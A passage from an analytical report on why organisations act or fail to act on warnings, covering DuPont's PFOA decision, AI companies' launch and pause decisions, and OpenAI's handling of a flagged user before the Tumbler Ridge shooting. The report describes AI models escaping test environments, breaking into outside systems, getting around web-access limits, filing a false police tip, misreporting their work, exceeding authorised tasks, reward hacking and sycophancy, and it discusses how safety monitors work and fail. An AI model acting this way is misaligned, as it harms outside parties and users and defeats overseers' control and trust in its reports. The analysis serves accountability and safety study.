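The estimate of harm covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed water districts. An independent science panel, set up under the class action settlement, had linked these diseases to PFOA in 2012. The estimate includes 21 extra cases of kidney cancer and 140 of thyroid disease a year. It uses a value of $3.6 million for each life lost, adds the cost of treatment, and excludes all environmental damage.

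These figures are rough. For instance, the kidney cancer estimate applies a doubled risk to all 70,000 people, although their exposure varied. The burner also could not have removed PFOA that was already in the ground. But for society as a whole, the burner would have been worth its cost if it had prevented just over 5% of the estimated harm, so the conclusion can hold even if the figures have large errors.

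### Was the chance of being caught below 19%?

Nobody at DuPont seems to have written down an estimate of the chance of being caught. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have seemed low, partly because companies were getting away with reporting very little. When the EPA offered a limited amnesty in 1991, chemical companies submitted 11,000 reports of possible risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

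They also point to four unlikely events behind DuPont's eventual liability. The Tennants found Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazard to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for blood tests and interviews, which made a large health study possible. If each event had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen only 6.25% of the time.

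That calculation gives the chance of one route to liability, and there may have been others. If there were four independent routes, each with a 6.25% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 23%, which is enough to make the burner worthwhile. The four events in the calculation are also not fully independent, since Bilott was behind more than one of them. The emails mainly increased the size of the sanction.

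In 2017 Shapira and Zingales cited 3M's escape from heavy liability as further evidence that the odds favoured polluters. The next year, 3M settled pollution claims against it for $850 million, as Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Pollute* reports. Evidence from the DuPont litigation had helped the case against 3M, so the two cases were not independent. Still, a chance of liability below 19% is plausible but unproven.

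### Why litigation, regulation and reputation all failed

Litigation was slow because the people drinking the water did not know PFOA existed. The Tennants noticed only because DuPont had dumped large quantities of it in a landfill near their farm. DuPont also made evidence harder to find. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The company numbered copies of a 1994 memo so that it could collect and shred them. DuPont made its largest payment about 16 years after the story came out in the early 2000s.

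The main US law on toxic chemicals, passed in 1976, presumed that chemicals already in use were safe. The EPA could not require tests of PFOA without evidence of a substantial risk, and DuPont held most of the evidence. This burden of proof gave the company an incentive not to investigate the chemical's risks. Shapira and Zingales report that when DuPont found exposure above its own guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150.

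Regulators also had reason to be lenient with a large local employer. The state official who signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting company that DuPont hired to carry out the agreement. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of withholding its findings on birth defects and drinking water. DuPont's lawyers said the allegations had no legal basis, and the company settled the next year.

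Damage to DuPont's reputation could have added to the legal sanctions, although the 19% calculation excludes it. But for a company's reputation to suffer, somebody has to uncover and publicise the harm, and customers, investors or employees have to believe the story and care enough to act. Local journalists avoided the subject, and neighbours shunned the Tennants. By the time the national press paid serious attention in 2003, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that blamed the other ten.

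The three deterrents all failed because they depended on information that DuPont controlled. The harm from PFOA was also delayed, which reduces the present value of a sanction and gives executives time to retire. It was spread among thousands of people, so each had little reason to pay for an investigation. And when a chemical raises the risk of a common disease, no patient can tell whether it caused their own illness. Shapira and Zingales estimate that 42 people a year in the exposed area would develop kidney cancer instead of 21, so half of them would have fallen ill anyway.

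Larger fines could encourage more concealment, so Shapira and Zingales favour rewards for whistleblowers, a tax on secret settlements and higher interest on damages when a company drags out a case.

### Calculation or drift

Even if a decision was profitable, profit may not have been the reason for it. Schmid's memo includes the cost of the burner and a discussion of liability, but no estimate of future sanctions. The only probability in the charts is a 1 in 5,000 chance that people at a trailer park near the plant would breathe more PFOA than the limit for workers allowed. Schmid called the basis for a decision "subjective".

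Shapira and Zingales cite an internal description of PFOA as DuPont's "number one legal issue" to argue that managers expected a very large sanction, but they date it to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the description is weak evidence of what managers expected in 1984. They also attribute their profit figures to Schmid's memo, but the copy of the memo and charts on ToxicDocs contains no profit figures. This discrepancy affects the case against stopping, but not the 19% result.

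A DuPont spokesman told Chicago Booth that the company had acted on a good-faith belief that low levels of C-8 were harmless, and that juries had not heard scientific evidence on whether C-8 caused the diseases. Zingales called the statement "highly misleading" because both sides had agreed to accept the science panel's conclusions.

The memo is good evidence that DuPont's managers said in 1984 that they believed PFOA was safe. It is weaker as a defence of the company's later conduct. DuPont learned in 1988 that PFOA caused cancer in animals, and a company that sincerely believed the chemical was safe would have had less reason to put off a study until somebody sued.

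DuPont may also have drifted into its choice without anyone making the 19% calculation. The burner was expensive for the business run by the managers closest to the decision, and they could keep discussing it while production grew. The documents do not indicate that DuPont's directors or chief executives took an active part. On this view, the company gave nobody a strong incentive to change course.

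Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was a respected company, which in theory should be least likely to pollute on this scale. The case is therefore a useful test of whether deterrence can fail, but it cannot show how often it does. Like other litigation archives, the record also omits companies that acted in time and those that polluted but were never caught.

### Why slow device recalls cost shareholders more

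Polluting was profitable for DuPont only if it counted the chance of never being caught. Once it was caught, delay proved expensive, because the sanctions cost five times as much as the burner. This is consistent with the larger stock market penalty for slow medical device recalls, since that finding covers only companies that eventually recalled a device.

The speed of punishment also matters. Investors react to a recall within days, but DuPont's largest payment came 33 years after the meeting. If DuPont had expected to pay the same $1.14 billion after one year, a chance of being caught of just over about 2% would have been enough to make the burner worthwhile.

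A faulty device is also easier to trace, because it carries the manufacturer's name, a doctor may see it fail, and the company must report injuries to the FDA. The residents of Little Hocking had none of these to help them. A faulty device also harms the manufacturer's own customers, who can buy from somebody else next time. Shapira and Zingales cite financial research showing that companies' reputations suffer much less when they harm outsiders than when they harm customers.

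If these differences explain the two results, they should also matter within a single industry. For example, the makers of a heart device that stops suddenly should lose more by waiting than the makers of an implant that slowly releases a toxic substance. Researchers could test this by comparing recall delays and penalties for devices that fail suddenly with those for devices whose harm takes years to appear.

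## AI companies' own accounts of how they handled warnings

Lawsuits revealed DuPont's reasoning about PFOA decades after the decision, whereas AI companies have sometimes explained within days or weeks how they handled a warning. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described one case in which it overrode a warning and two in which it stopped work because of one. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has described how it found its models taking unintended actions on real websites. These accounts include some frank admissions, but each company chose what to disclose.

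### What a company sees before launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a new ChatGPT model went through in spring 2025. Automated tests scored the model on fixed sets of problems in areas such as maths and coding. Experienced staff talked to each new model and judged whether it behaved as it should, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests covered malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then gave the new model to a small share of users in an A/B test and looked at how they used it and how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

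Only some of these checks could stop a launch. The safety tests could, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a release, and a bad result did not require any particular action.

For the most severe risks, AI companies set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI published its first thresholds in December 2023 in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "Critical", the framework's top level for cybersecurity, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

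A capability threshold can give a warning before anyone is hurt, because it depends on what a model can do in tests. It also commits the company before anyone knows which product is at stake or how much money a delay would cost.

### GPT-4o: good ratings and a vague unease

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the checks before launch measured it.

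OpenAI saw the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and launched it. It could also have delayed the update for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers. This looks like a case for Pauker and Kassirer's middle option, a test. Some of OpenAI's researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance, so they might have been able to build a rough test quickly.

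The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday, three days after completing the rollout, it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The full response delay was longer because it began with the testers' doubts, which OpenAI did not date. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many people to the update.

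OpenAI said the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and over-reliance. The company described the launch as "the wrong call".

The good ratings were weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic. In the update, OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it believes helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the updated model partly by the same kind of clicks. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well on such a test.

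Suppose one update in ten has a fault of this kind. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones, their unease raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 31%. If users then give good ratings to 80% of the faulty updates and 60% of the sound ones, good ratings raise the probability further, to 37%. A manager reassured by those ratings would lower the estimate when it should rise. Good ratings would be reassuring about other faults, such as wrong answers that users notice.

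*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) explains why a company might trust the numbers anyway. AI researchers make their careers by raising measurable scores, and OpenAI probably had hundreds of scores to look at. Models also often seem a bit odd, and it is hard to work out what is odd about them. Lambert blames the model's flattery on errors in training and testing. He disagrees with some respected people in the field, who thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only when users complained. He bases his view partly on conversations with people who shape models' behaviour at several companies, who told him that keeping users hooked was not a priority. Their accounts are useful evidence, although insiders have a reason to say this.

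Hindsight bias affects OpenAI's account too. The company wrote that, in retrospect, the testers "were hinting at something important", but it didn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. If testers had been uneasy about all five, their unease about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem.

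After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it concluded that no launch is small. It also said it had not focused enough on how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

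### Astra: a danger that OpenAI could not rule out

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About two weeks later, the company tested Astra, an upcoming model that had not been involved in the incident, and found large gains in cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability.

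OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. It could instead have stopped all work on the model, or continued while it ran more tests. It announced the decision on 7 August, a few days after the tests and within a day of reaching its conclusion.

OpenAI's slowdown was a response to both a written threshold and a break-in, the Hugging Face incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says that it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI later explained that this pause followed the break-in.

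On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the largest training run had restarted on 28 August, that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after OpenAI announced the pause. How much the pause delayed the release is not publicly known, because the original release date was unclear, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

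OpenAI's warning proved correct, and the company used the time to prepare. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick its Astra model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Because it still failed to refuse about one in twelve, OpenAI added other layers of protection.

It is less clear whether OpenAI stopped early enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, points out that the company's models had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that in late September OpenAI said it would again halt some training of its top models, this time on tasks involving external tools, so the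 August measures had evidently not solved the problem.

### An alert that nobody can explain

One of those August measures added a rule for alarms from the automated monitors that check what OpenAI's more capable models do during training and testing. If a monitor detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

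OpenAI's rule reverses the burden of proof that NASA's managers applied to Columbia. The people who want the work to continue have to show that the alarm is false, and the work stops if nobody knows what happened.

Such a rule makes sense when stopping is cheap and easy to undo. Suppose a needless pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a break-in at another company would do $50 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 1,000 alarms is real. A recall costs far more and cannot be undone, so a manufacturer that recalled a product after every unexplained complaint would soon go out of business.

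OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, so with another 30 minutes to investigate, a model could carry on for about an hour.

The weak point is probably the people who decide that an alarm is false, because they will see many false alarms and they include the research team, which wants its training run to finish. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

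A company can stop a test automatically instead of relying on a person to decide whether to stop it. Anthropic built a monitor for its tests that blocks a model's attempt to leave the test environment and ends the task before alerting a person.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved before launch

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, or went beyond its authorised task without checking back. It also did worse than the previous version on two safety tests, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name in the press reports.

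According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. This improvement may be connected to the failures, because a model that is less likely to give up may also be less likely to stop at the limits of its instructions. If so, OpenAI had a problem like the one with GPT-4o, where training for something users like also produced something harmful.

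OpenAI could have launched the model with a warning, delayed it for more training or dropped it. Jain said that safety always involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Without the date of the failed tests, outsiders cannot work out how long OpenAI took to respond, but no ChatGPT user was exposed to the model in the meantime.

The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to cancel a product. But OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it was giving up an upgrade rather than its main product.

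After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that deception could block a launch, and it did block the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. A written rule was also in place by then, since OpenAI lists a blocking alignment test before internal use among the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.) OpenAI had also made a more demanding promise, to block a launch when the scores look good and only the testers are worried. This case did not test that promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed on test scores.

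Shelving a model protects only the people who would have used it. Models can also do harm inside the company before anyone decides whether to launch them, as Anthropic found. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too.

### Anthropic: a false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data or got around limits on its web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had informed each agency and the White House.

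Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. Its instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from filling in forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

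Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. Strictly speaking, only the nine days count as response delay. In some more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, most of the time also passed before anyone at the company knew.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
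|---|---|---|---|
| Access to three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 27 July |
| Access to another organisation's systems | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| False tip to the police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |

The strict definition favors Anthropic, because the records of these events were on its computers all along. The CPSC presumes that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found. But diligence is hard to define for a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts, its term for the records of what its models did. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts from its tests. The first three break-ins came from six runs, and a random 1% sample would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of them.

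Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's 21 July disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic began the review two days later, found signs of a problem the same day and immediately stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It published its findings on 30 July. Judging by these dates, Anthropic was not waiting for a rival to disclose a problem first, as some carmakers may do.

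According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests, and missed a group that included the January incident. It also missed the false tip, which was only five days old when the review began, because the tip came from an ordinary web task. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases as severe. A wider first search might have found the tip two months sooner.

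Anthropic also changed its description of the problem. In July it called the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the main fault was in how people had set up the tests. A month later it said the break-ins reflected both poor security and two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, so it had some warning of them. The July description implied a need for better-sealed test environments, and the August one implied a need for changes in training as well.

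After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company says the cut-off will last until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. This is another rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restore access. Anthropic also tested new blocking tools on the cases it had reported, and the tools stopped every one. This was a fairly easy test because the company already knew what those cases looked like.

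The false tip was a near miss that did no known damage because it was marked as spam in the police website's records, for reasons officials did not explain. Nothing Anthropic did kept it from reaching detectives. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* quotes the police as saying that their safeguards did not lessen the seriousness of the incident. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis may change its view.

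### Why OpenAI launched once and stopped twice

The table compares the four decisions.

| | GPT-4o | Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude on real websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Testers' impressions | Test results and expert assessments | Test results | Records of real actions |
| Written rule | None for sycophancy | Capability threshold | Blocking alignment test | No capability threshold involved |
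| Likely harm | Gradual, to users | Sudden, to outsiders | Unauthorised actions and false reports to users | Interference with outside websites |
| Cost of stopping | A late update | Delayed research and release | A cancelled launch | Tests without live internet |
| Recent public incident | None comparable | Hugging Face | Several that summer | The July break-ins |
| Decision | Launch | Pause | Shelve | Cut off access |

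The size of the sacrifice does not explain these decisions well. Holding back one of many GPT-4o updates would have been a small sacrifice for OpenAI, whereas the security work in August brought what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI went ahead when stopping required the least sacrifice, yet stopped in two cases that required a large one. But all the stops were partial or short. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says of the two companies' pauses that "neither is stopping". We cannot tell from these cases what either company would do if safety required it to give up a main product for a year.

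Written rules fit the pattern better, because OpenAI had a rule for GPT-6.1 Astra and a test the model could fail, but had neither for sycophancy. OpenAI also needed little certainty to act under the rule, and it acted when it could not rule out the danger. But rules still leave room for judgment. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

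The type of harm may also affect how companies respond. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the victim can identify the culprit, but if a chatbot gradually makes someone more dependent or impulsive, both the user and the chatbot's developer may fail to notice. DuPont delayed acting on PFOA, which was similarly hard to link to any one person's illness.

The effect of earlier embarrassment is harder to separate from other factors. OpenAI paused work on GPT-6.1 Astra 17 days after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, when journalists and the White House were paying close attention. A nonprofit later sued the company over the incident, and OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". Carmakers make more voluntary recalls after bad press, and AI companies may respond the same way. Embarrassment over GPT-4o may also have made OpenAI more careful about Astra.

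Four cases are too few to decide between at least four explanations, but one of Anthropic's earlier decisions helps a little. In February 2026, its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. They recognised this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks, months before the public incidents. So a company can act on a qualitative warning without a scandal, at least when it loses only three days of work by doing so.

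Unlike the staff in February, the GPT-4o testers could not say what was wrong. The reluctance to act without a known cause, also seen in the recall experiment, may explain much of OpenAI's decision to launch. If so, a company can best respond to a vague warning by giving the person who raised it time and help to work out what is wrong.

### How far to trust a company's own account

OpenAI published two explanations of the GPT-4o update in the same week. In the first, it said it had relied too much on short-term user feedback but did not mention the testers' doubts. Anyone who read only that version would have thought nobody had noticed a problem before launch. Anthropic's first account of the July break-ins was also incomplete, because the company had not yet found the January case. Early accounts are valuable because memories are fresh, but companies often write them before they know what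 happened.

OpenAI's second account is more believable because it made the company look worse. OpenAI could have left out the testers, and few people would have known. Claims that favour a company deserve more doubt. For example, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but it bases this on tests it ran itself after the incident.

Companies also have more reason to publicise pausing a launch than overriding their testers. A pause makes a company look responsible, and if the reason is that a model may be dangerously capable, announcing it also promotes the model. If a company ignores its testers and nothing obvious goes wrong, it has no reason to tell anyone. We know about the GPT-4o decision because users noticed the result within days. There may have been other launches that testers had doubts about, some harmless and some harmful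 in ways that nobody has traced to the model.

Companies' own accounts also can't include incidents they haven't found. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. Anthropic's fourth break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, until the company found it while preparing files for an outside reviewer.

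Outsiders can check some of these accounts. The police department's statement gives the date Anthropic discovered the false tip, and without that date nobody could separate the 72 days from the nine. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident from its own testing of Claude in August. Evaluators embedded in the companies could check more, since they might see warnings that never led to an incident. But companies still do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

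The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded that advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, so even an honest company may find it harder to give a full account in future.

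## Court filings and employee accounts of warnings about chatbots

Lawsuits and employees can reveal warnings that AI companies did not publish, but the evidence varies in quality. A plaintiff's allegations are claims that no court has yet accepted, and press reports often rely on unnamed employees. The public evidence about OpenAI is mostly allegations, press reports and the company's replies, while the evidence about Meta includes internal messages.

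### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Six of the victims were children, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

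OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months earlier. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, an NPR report published by WXXI News.

Banning a user stops misuse from one account, but it does not protect anyone the user might attack. It can also make a dangerous user harder to monitor, because the company may not recognize them if they return under another name.

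The table sorts the main claims about OpenAI's decision by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| The system flagged "gun violence activity and planning" | Allegation | Lawsuit on behalf of an injured 12-year-old |
| Employees saw a sign of possible real-world violence and wanted to alert police | Press report | People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal |
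| Two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat | Allegation | Plaintiffs |
| The global affairs team overruled the safety team | Allegation | Plaintiffs in the September lawsuits |
| The chief executive and other leaders overruled the safety team | Allegation | British Columbia |
| The case fell below the threshold for telling police | Company reply | OpenAI |
| Public relations played no part | Company reply | OpenAI's chief strategy officer |

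### Privacy, over-reporting and the alleged veto

The Wall Street Journal's report, which Mint summarises, describes a wider disagreement inside OpenAI. In summer 2025, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to agree on when to tell the police about a user. OpenAI was making roughly 15 to 30 such referrals a year, and the investigators wanted many more. The legal team argued for more user privacy, reportedly echoing the views of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI said that over-reporting can also do harm, for instance when an unannounced police visit distresses a young person and their family.

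Privacy is a serious argument against reporting users to the police. Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they want help, and they may stop if they expect a visit from the police.

The plaintiffs in 30 lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026 allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes their claim that the risk of deaths either did not matter or was acceptable for the sake of "protecting the corporate brand".

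Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" to say Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no part.

The claim about Lehane is weakly supported so far. The plaintiffs made it "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but cannot yet prove it, and did not specify whether Lehane or someone under him made the decision. British Columbia's lawsuit instead blames Altman and other leaders. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, the province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Its lawsuit therefore does not independently confirm the newspaper's account.

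Kwon's denial is fairly credible because it is specific and OpenAI's emails could easily disprove it in discovery if it were false. But it leaves open whether another leader overruled the investigators. In the statement NPR quoted, Kwon did not deny that they had recommended a referral. He and the Wall Street Journal's sources could both be right if the dispute was between investigators and lawyers who all worked for him.

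### Many write about violence, but few act

OpenAI's stated rule is to notify the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its staff had other alarming cases to consider besides Van Rootselaar's chats, which now look like an obvious warning. A teenager in Texas had ChatGPT role-play shooting his teachers and classmates, and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and employees know of no violence by him since.

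OpenAI reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. If that student never attacks anyone, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the police prevented an attack or the report was a false alarm.

Even a good reviewer will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough, which is called the base-rate problem. Suppose a company flags 100,000 users a year for violent messages, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. Under a broad rule, the company reports 90% of the future attackers and 2% of the other flagged users, which is nine attackers and about 2,000 others. Under a narrow rule, it reports 20% of the future attackers and 0.02% of the others, which is two attackers and about 20 others.

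| Hypothetical result | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Other users reported | About 2,000 | About 20 |
| Chance that a reported user is a future attacker | 0.45%, or 1 in 223 | 9%, or 1 in 11 |

More than 99% of the broad rule's reports are false alarms, but the rule could still be worth having. Suppose each report costs $10,000 in police time and distress, a police visit prevents a planned attack half the time, and an attack does $50 million of harm. The action threshold is then 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. The broad rule would cost about $20 million a year and prevent $225 million of harm.

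That calculation assumes the police can follow up every report. If they can properly investigate only 100 reports and have no way to pick out the most serious, they will probably reach none of the nine attackers reported under the broad rule. Under the narrow rule, they could investigate all 22 reports and would reach both attackers. A company that wants to report more users therefore needs to rank its reports by seriousness.

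There is evidence that over-reporting burdens the police, although it concerns child exploitation rather than shootings. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites testimony by Jonathan Talley, who commands a state unit that investigates crimes against children online. Talley said that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". About 75% of the reports also required a warrant before officers could read them, because nobody at Meta had reviewed them. OpenAI's investigators had reviewed Van Rootselaar's chats, so a report from them would probably have been more useful.

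We can't judge the investigators without knowing how many other users they considered a credible threat that year, and how many of those users went on to attack someone. If they were right about one user in five, overruling them was reckless. At one in 1,000, the decision is harder to criticise, though it may still have been wrong.

OpenAI now says it would refer an account like Van Rootselaar's to the police. It may have learned that its old threshold was too high, or it may be reacting to one terrible outcome. Knowing how many harmless users it also refers under the new rule would help show which explanation is right.

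### The lawsuits and the unsealed chats

Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge to apologise for not alerting the police. Seven families of victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 lawsuits followed in September. British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking damages and changes to how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. In the Winnipeg Free Press article *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), Premier David Eby says the September lawsuits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation.

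By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits and asked the court to dismiss them all. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects the chats and that the company had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff had invoked a California rule that requires psychotherapists to protect third parties. OpenAI replied that neither Altman nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. These arguments concern what the law required, so they do not contradict Altman's apology for failing to do more.

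OpenAI also pointed out that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The lack of any mention of the school somewhat supports OpenAI's position, because a threat without a target is harder to call imminent. The drop in use has little bearing on the decision in June, and someone may write less because they have lost interest or finished planning.

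On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, with narrow redactions for material such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had argued that Canadian privacy law and a continuing police investigation justified keeping the logs sealed. Corley noted that neither the police nor British Columbia had asked for them to stay sealed. She described ChatGPT's responses as a central issue, since the user had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health.

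Outsiders will be able to see in the logs much of what OpenAI's reviewers saw, but not who overruled the reviewers or why. They will also read the messages knowing what happened later. A fairer test would be to give threat-assessment experts the messages up to June 2025, mixed with those of flagged users who never hurt anyone, and ask which users they would report.

### Meta's companion chatbots

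Meta's safety staff faced an easier problem than OpenAI's investigators, who had to predict what one user would do. Meta's staff were warning about how the company was designing its own product.

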